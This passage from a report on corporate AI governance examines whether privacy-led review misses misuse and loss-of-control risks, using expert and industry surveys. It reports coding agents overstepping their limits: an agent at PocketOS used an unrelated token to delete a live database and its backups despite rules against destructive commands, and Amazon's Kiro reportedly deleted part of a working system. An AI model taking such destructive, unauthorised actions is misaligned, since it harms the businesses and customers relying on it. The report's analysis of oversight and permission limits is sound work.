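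IBM's AI oversight grew out of its chief privacy office, yet IBM acknowledged a form of loss of control that Microsoft and Meta did not mention in the documents the researchers examined. This shows that a company can give its privacy office a leading role in AI and still acknowledge loss of control, which complicates the criticism of privacy-led governance. One company is not enough to show that privacy teams are good at spotting such risks, and IBM may have written about agents because it develops AI.

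### Whether companies mention the worst risks

Companies might reasonably ignore minor risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 to estimate how serious each of the same 24 risks is. The experts answered in three rounds. Between rounds, they saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

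For the risks they knew best, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Top 100 companies acknowledging it |
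|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to release AI at the expense of safety) | 16.6% | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Power centralisation (control by the owners of powerful AI) | 18.0% | 0% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 16% |

The researchers compared how severe the experts thought each risk was with how many companies acknowledged it. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), so companies showed no clear tendency to mention severe risks more often than milder ones. But with only 23 usable risks, the data could also fit a moderate negative relationship or a weak positive one.

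Of the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk and only two acknowledged misalignment. Judgments of severity cannot explain that difference, because the experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm at 39.4% for discrimination and 39.3% for misalignment.

The experts' probabilities are opinions, and specialists in AI risk may overestimate the dangers they study. The estimates also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The order of the five risks in the table means little because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

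### Industry and responsibility

A risk can be grave for the world but have little to do with a particular company. The experts also rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk, on a five-point scale. Among the top 100 companies, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability, which suggests that companies pay some attention to their own exposure. But even when experts considered an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies did not acknowledge that risk in 77% of cases.

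The risks that companies acknowledged varied widely by industry. Among the 21 biggest financial companies, 52% acknowledged fraud and 29% acknowledged loss of privacy. Of the 11 biggest chemical and pharmaceutical companies, seven acknowledged discrimination, but none mentioned the risks of weapons and cyberattacks or of dangerous capabilities. Some of these companies use AI to search for new medicines, and similar tools can propose toxic molecules. Any comparison of privacy-led companies with others therefore has to take industry into account.

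On another five-point scale, the experts rated deployers' responsibility for dangerous capabilities at 4.1 on average, compared with 4.9 for general-purpose developers. Deployers' scores for discrimination and for loss of privacy were only slightly higher, at 4.3 each. Saeri and colleagues argue, however, that action by deployers would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. A deployer's responsibility may therefore lie mostly in what it allows an AI system to do.

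Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organisations in February and March 2024. Eighty-eight percent of the organisations said the developers of the underlying models were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. If that view is still common, it could explain why so few deployers mention dangerous capabilities, whichever department is in charge of AI governance.

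### Silence on this scale has other causes

Privacy teams probably lead AI governance at too few companies to be the main reason that 96 of the top 100 did not acknowledge dangerous capabilities. If privacy teams lead it at 22 of the 100, the share in IAPP's 2024 survey, other departments are in charge at no fewer than 74 of the 96. Counting legal, compliance and ethics departments along with privacy teams would raise the share to about half, which would still leave at least 46 of the 96 with some other department in charge.

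Privacy-led companies might still be less likely than others to acknowledge these risks, but the numbers are too small to tell. If four of 100 companies acknowledge a risk and 22 of the 100 are privacy-led, there is a 36% chance that none of the four is privacy-led, even if the department makes no difference.

Companies may also manage risks they don't acknowledge. Seventy-one of the top 100 companies described at least one safeguard against AI risks, while 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging any risk. Saeri and colleagues had hoped to match each safeguard to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

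A company's acknowledgement of a risk doesn't show that the company manages it, because its policy on AI risk may go much further than what its engineers do. Reuel and colleagues found that 9% of organisations had reached the highest level for their rules and processes, but only 0.8% had reached it for putting safeguards into practice.

### How professionals rank the risks

Surveys of people who work on digital risk show a different order of concerns. In IAPP's 2026 index, the most common choice, at 24%, was political pressure to give governance and compliance lower priority. AI making harmful outcomes worse or more likely came next at 23%, followed by fragmented rules at 22% and state-backed cyberattacks at 21%. Neither privacy nor discrimination was in the top ten.

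A year earlier, 58% of respondents to IAPP's index had chosen risk to privacy, more than any other risk, and 30% had chosen discrimination and bias. But the two years' percentages are not comparable. The top ten answers in 2025 add up to 445%, so respondents must have chosen more than four risks each on average, while those in 2026 chose only three. A privacy officer who chooses fewer risks might leave out privacy because the company already handles it well.

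*Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents chose at least one geopolitical risk and 77% chose at least one organisational risk. The organisational risks included obstacles to respondents' own work, such as small budgets and outdated ways of managing data. The survey shows that these professionals worry about AI, but not which harms worry them, because the AI option did not distinguish between, for example, a biased recruitment tool and an agent that attacks a network.

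Security and audit staff appear to think more about attackers than IAPP's respondents do. In an ISACA poll of 2,963 professionals, 59% expected AI-driven cyber threats and deepfakes to keep them awake at night in 2026. Their training or duties may explain the difference, but so may the poll's wording, because ISACA offered AI-driven attacks as a specific answer. Saniuk-Heinig describes a smaller difference in *Whose risk is it anyway?* In discussions of the 2025 index, professionals in different roles shared many concerns, including cybersecurity, but differed in how strongly they felt them and which they would tackle first.

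In the 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues, 51% of executives considered privacy and data governance a relevant AI risk, compared with 47% for cybersecurity, 45% for reliability and only 29% for discrimination and fairness. Yet in the largest companies' public documents two years later, discrimination was the risk mentioned most often and privacy came fourth. The two samples differ, but the contrast is another reason not to treat public statements as a direct measure of what worries managers. The survey's list of risks did not include dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so the answers cannot show whether executives cared about either.

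### The opposite gap in AI laboratories

If a department's work narrows its attention, AI research teams should have blind spots too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

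The companies increasingly focused on alignment, which means making models behave as intended, and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted eight company papers on misinformation and 53 university papers. They counted nine company papers and 53 university papers on medical uses of AI. The universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall, which explains only part of these differences.

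The companies' researchers may be neglecting bias, or they may be leaving it to colleagues who publish less. Research papers do not show how a company reviews its products. The classification was approximate because it relied on keywords and on language models that read only titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about human extinction, but counting papers cannot establish either cause.

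Company researchers wrote mostly about alignment and testing, while developers' reports and policies mentioned discrimination far more often than misalignment. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are in both samples. A company's researchers and the people who write its annual report work in the same industry and under the same laws, so those factors cannot easily explain why they stress different risks. This supports the idea that people in different parts of a company notice different risks, although research papers and annual reports also have different readers and purposes. The comparison does not show whether a company would manage different risks if it moved AI governance from one department to another.

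### A test of cause and effect

As a first step, researchers could add the department that leads AI governance to Saeri and colleagues' public data on the 200 companies. They could then compare privacy-led companies with others of similar size in the same industry. They would learn most about discrimination, fraud and cyberattacks, which dozens of companies acknowledge. But they would struggle to find out which department leads at each company, because few companies replied to the earlier email. They also could not rule out that companies chose privacy teams to lead because of the risks they already faced.

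A stronger test would follow companies that move AI governance from one department to another. Researchers would need each company's internal AI reviews for about two years before and after the move, and the same records from similar companies that made no change. The comparison companies would show how much reviews changed for other reasons, such as a new law or a well-known cyberattack.

Invented figures show how the calculation would work. Each percentage is the share of AI reviews that mention misuse.

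| Companies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that move AI governance from IT to privacy | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| 40 similar companies that leave it with IT | 31% | 29% | −2 points |

Misuse became a less common topic in both groups, so the estimated effect of the move is the difference between the two changes, a fall of six points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the move. Records from earlier years would help check that.

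A company might give AI governance to its privacy team because it is about to start handling medical records. Its reviews would then mention privacy more often regardless of which team wrote them. Moves like Randstad's, which followed an executive's departure, would give clearer evidence. Researchers should also study companies that take AI governance away from their privacy teams. If the department affects which risks companies manage, attention to misuse should rise after those moves.

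A reorganisation often changes the staff and budget as well as the department. To separate these effects, researchers could compare moves that kept the same reviewers under a new manager with moves that brought in new reviewers. If the reviews changed only when new reviewers arrived, the reviewers' skills would be a more likely cause than their place in the company.

The researchers should also measure more than how often a risk appears on a form, because privacy teams may be better at paperwork. They could count the projects that a review changed, tested or stopped, with the department's name hidden from the people counting. Finally, they would need a list of all the AI systems each company bought or built. Otherwise, a privacy team that reviewed only projects with personal data could appear thorough, because its records would omit systems it never saw, such as a coding agent.

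## AI agents, misuse and ways to widen the review

A before-and-after study would take years, and companies have to decide now which AI systems to review. Many could argue that their privacy teams can keep the review narrow and leave testing for weapons risks to the model's developer. An insurer that rents a chatbot, for example, can't retrain the model behind it and employs no chemists who could judge whether the answers would help somebody make a weapon. The developer can run that test once and fix the model for every customer.

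This argument works well for what a model knows but poorly for what a company lets an AI agent do, because the deployer chooses the agent's passwords, permissions and spending limit, and decides which actions need a person's approval.

### What each company controls

| Danger | What the developer can do | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps somebody design a weapon | Test the model, train it to refuse, watch for abuse | Choose a supplier that publishes its tests, limit who has access |
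| An agent deletes live records | Train it to ask before irreversible steps | Keep powerful passwords out of its reach, store backups elsewhere |
| An agent overspends | Offer spending limits and approval settings | Set the limit and name the approver |
| A fraudster talks a chatbot into handing over an account | Make the model harder to manipulate | Stop the chatbot from changing accounts |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it recommends dividing responsibility clearly among developers, deployers, operators and users. It also treats limits on an agent's tools and permissions as the main defence against harmful actions, and deployers set many of those limits.

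Deployers also can't assume that developers always control their own models. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), several developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

An AI review that starts only with the company's own AI projects will miss criminals' use of AI, no matter which department runs the review. If a fraudster clones the finance director's voice and orders a transfer, the company bears the loss, but it has not bought or built an AI system, so there is no project to review. Its best protection is probably a payments rule, such as calling the director back on a known number, and reviewing the company's own AI projects will never lead to one.

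### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where programmers test changes on a copy of the system, when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token, a kind of password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the live data and the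 backups.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make that choice obvious. Both accept that the token in this case could do far more than its job required.

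The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane published the agent's later explanation as a "confession" that it had broken those rules. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the rules did not prevent the deletion.

A privacy-led review could easily have let this agent through. The request would have described a programming tool for a test environment, and if an analyst had asked which personal data the task needed, the answer would have been "none". Even in a full review, the usual questions about what data the supplier receives and how long it keeps that data would not have uncovered the token.

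However, privacy law gives reviewers a reason to ask about backups. The GDPR counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and calls for companies to be able to restore data after an accident. A careful privacy analyst at a European company could have asked where the backups were and whether anyone had tried restoring them. Asking would not have stopped the deletion, but it could have spared the rental firms a weekend of disruption.

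A security team that relied on a questionnaire might have done no better, because Crane would have unknowingly given the wrong answer about what the token could do. Somebody had to search the programmers' machines for stored passwords and test what each one could do. Engineers can do that work just as well for a privacy team as for any other department.

### A disputed failure at Amazon

Amazon develops and uses the coding agent Kiro. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers reportedly let Kiro make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and rebuilt part of a working system. A tool that shows customers their cloud-computing costs was then unavailable in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours.

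Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any programming tool, or without one. It says the disruption was extremely limited and that it received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, an Amazon employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second outage is entirely false.

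The dispute makes little difference to what a reviewer should have checked. Either the engineers gave an agent too much freedom or somebody gave it too much access, and both are the deployer's choices. Amazon made this point in saying that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that the tool asks first by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. After the incident, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. A review triggered only by personal data could well have missed the episode, since the affected service deals with companies' spending on computing.

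Reports of rogue agents need checking before anyone bases a policy on them. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied that an agent had erased the edited footage of a reality series (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells security software. We also can't calculate a failure rate from a count of failures without knowing how many agents were running.

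### Who approves, and who can stop it

ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology how their organisations supervise AI. Only 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said people step in only after an alert, and 20% did not know.

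The 36% figure does not by itself measure good practice, because approval matters most for actions that are hard to reverse, and the poll did not separate those. Nobody needs to approve each line of a meeting summary, and staff asked to approve everything would soon click "yes" without reading. Reviewing decisions afterwards works for a biased recruitment tool, where a company can go back to rejected applicants, but it could not have saved PocketOS's database.

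Of the respondents, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even the 35-second cut-off that OpenAI has built for its research models would have been too slow. A fast shutdown still helps when an agent keeps going after its first mistake, but to prevent a single destructive command, a company needs to set limits before the agent starts.

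Only 43% of ISACA's respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down. Some of them may work far from the teams that would do it, but an auditor or privacy officer who doesn't know whether the process exists can hardly have checked it during a review. ISACA did not break down these answers by which department leads AI governance, so they are evidence of a general weakness, not of one specific to privacy teams.

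### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger based on capabilities as well as data | Reviews of systems that can do damage without personal data | More reviews, and staff who understand permissions | Agents that nobody reports, powers that nobody knows about |
| A standard list of risks | A prompt to consider misuse and loss of control every time | A little time per review | Projects that never reach review, risks missing from the list |
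| A joint committee with security and engineering | Technical knowledge before approval | Senior staff's time, slower decisions | Anything that nobody sends to it, advice that nobody follows |
| A separate AI risk office | Specialists with time for the work | Salaries, overlap with other teams | Data-protection duties that stay with the privacy team |

The trigger for review should come first, because the other three changes have no effect on a project that no reviewer sees. A company could review any AI system that uses personal data or that can change live systems, spend money or contact outsiders without approval. Singapore's regulator offers a similar test in its May 2026 guidance, where it assesses a use of agents by data access, access to external systems, autonomy and task complexity, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*.

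The wording of the question that triggers a review affects which agents get reviewed. A question about purpose would not have flagged PocketOS's agent, whose purpose was harmless, but a question about everything the agent could access might have, provided that somebody checked.

The extra work could be modest or could seriously strain a privacy team, depending on how long each review takes. IAPP's estimate of privacy teams' workload implies that each employee works about 1,760 hours a year. If a company had 200 agents to review and each review took two and a half hours, IAPP's assumption for an average privacy task, the reviews would take up just over a quarter of one person's year. If checking permissions properly took 20 hours per agent, the reviews would occupy more than two people full time, and the median privacy team has five. A company could reserve the longer check for agents that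 can do something irreversible.

Reviews triggered by a product's capabilities also have to happen more than once. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan points out that AI often arrives as a new feature in software a company already uses, so the company may learn little about the current product from an old purchasing review. He wants someone to be responsible for deciding whether to reassess a service when its capabilities change.

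A standard list of risks is the easiest remedy, and the research on managers' attention gives some reason to expect it to work, since people notice more when asked for more. Companies can use existing lists. The Singapore framework includes both data breaches and disruption to connected systems, and Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, cites the framework's example of an agent deleting a production codebase. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers five areas of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

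The list should contain questions that deployers can answer. Most companies can't tell whether a model could help build a weapon, but they can find out whether the developer has published its safety tests, who in the company will have access, and whether anyone would notice abuse. Teams can still answer these questions out of habit, and one that writes "not applicable" under loss of control for its fiftieth chatbot may do the same for its first agent. Reviewers should therefore ask for proof that a limit works, such as a failed attempt to delete a test database with the agent's own password.

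The same guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, offers a sensible standard for those limits. Until methods for testing agents mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A reviewer can apply this standard without predicting how an agent will fail, by asking what would happen if the agent did the worst thing its permissions allow. The coding agent that scored 3 on the privacy team's form could shut off the water supply.

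### What committees achieve

A joint committee would bring people who understand cybersecurity and physical equipment into the decision. IAPP believes that an effective committee reduces companies' problems with AI governance, and in its survey, committees were less common among respondents who reported such problems. Of all respondents working on AI governance, 49% had a committee, compared with 41% of those who reported an unclear mandate, 40% of those whose boards did not understand AI, and 37% of those whose boards did not understand AI governance.

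The 41% is the share of organisations with an unclear mandate that had a committee, not the share of organisations with a committee that had an unclear mandate. Overall, 44% reported an unclear mandate. If both questions went to the same people, about 37% of those with a committee reported this problem, compared with about 51% of those without.

Company size alone could produce a gap like this. In the invented example below, large companies have clearer mandates and more committees than small ones, but having a committee makes no difference to how clear the mandate is at companies of either size.

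| Companies | With a committee | Of these, unclear mandate | Without a committee | Of these, unclear mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 large | 70 | 21 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| 100 small | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All 200 | 90 | 33 (37%) | 110 | 57 (52%) |

IAPP's data give good reason to suspect this. Among organisations that needed one to ten more people for AI governance, 36% had a committee, compared with 87% of those that needed 21 to 30. About half of the organisations that used AI had one, compared with 9% of those that did not. Larger organisations tended to have more mature programmes. Causation could also run the other way, because a board that already understands AI is more likely to set up a committee.

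Having a committee showed no visible connection with some of the problems more relevant to this section. Among respondents who said their organisation had yet to fully establish AI risk management, 49% had a committee, the same share as in the whole group. Among those without tangible measures of AI governance, 50% had one. A committee may settle who is in charge without improving what those people know about the risks.

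To review AI agents well, a committee needs an engineer who can explain what a system can access and a security specialist who attends from the start. It also needs power over projects, and published accounts of Mastercard's council don't make clear whether it had that power. At most companies, senior staff could not review every chatbot, so the committee depends on the review trigger and the first reviewer to send it the right cases.

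### Specialists and security chiefs

A separate AI risk office could employ people to do the slow work that PocketOS needed, such as finding stray passwords and testing backups. A bank with hundreds of agents might justify the salaries, but a small manufacturer probably couldn't and might do better to pay an outside tester for a week. The gaps in AI developers' own safety frameworks suggest that specialists would still miss some risks, and somebody would still have to handle privacy and bias.

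Giving the chief information security officer (CISO) a larger role may be a cheaper way to get similar skills. Gu, a CISO, observes that many privacy principles depend on controls close to the security team, including access rights, logging and incident response. For example, a privacy team can write a rule that allows an AI tool for office work but not for customer complaints or health records, but enforcing that rule requires access controls and monitoring.

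PocketOS supports Gu's case, since a narrower token and separate backups are ordinary security measures. But Gu's examples mostly concern information that leaks or that the company uses for the wrong purpose. A security chief who followed them closely would protect prompts and logs but might still overlook the pumps. Security training also doesn't prepare someone to judge whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants fairly. Gu wants security chiefs to connect the legal, privacy, data and business teams, which is a more modest role than running everything. Few organisations seem to see them as ultimately responsible for AI. Among ISACA's respondents, 13% named the CISO, 28% named the board or executives and 20% did not know.

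### The case against splitting the work

Involving more departments in a review makes it easier for each to assume that another has done the work, whereas a privacy team in sole charge knows that the job is its own. For example, a privacy analyst might approve a water company's coding agent because she expects the security team to check its passwords. The security team might then see her approval and assume that somebody has already checked them. Engineers who have to answer the same questions on three forms may also start pasting in their earlier answers. Navrina Singh of Credo AI blames inconsistent AI assessments on this kind of division among privacy, legal, security and risk teams.

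That is a strong objection to separate reviews, but a company can share the work without separating it. Engineers could fill in one form, which goes into one inventory, and their answers could decide which specialists see it. One named person would be responsible for making sure each specialist replied. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a single accountable leader has to hear from the other departments. Schellman sells audits, so it gains when companies doubt their governance, but its survey found a real conflict of interest to avoid. At 42% of organisations, the chief information officer or head of IT decides which AI to buy, and Schellman says the same executive usually answers for any harm. That executive has an incentive to rate the purchase as low-risk.

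The person in charge of the review should therefore not be the buyer. A privacy officer could do the job, but a data protection officer who took it on would have to stay out of decisions about how the company processes personal data. Houlihan adds that whoever oversees an agent needs the authority and the ability to stop it, and recommends exercises to test whether staff know whom to call. The water company could start with its coding agent by asking the night shift to cut off the agent's access and timing how long it takes.
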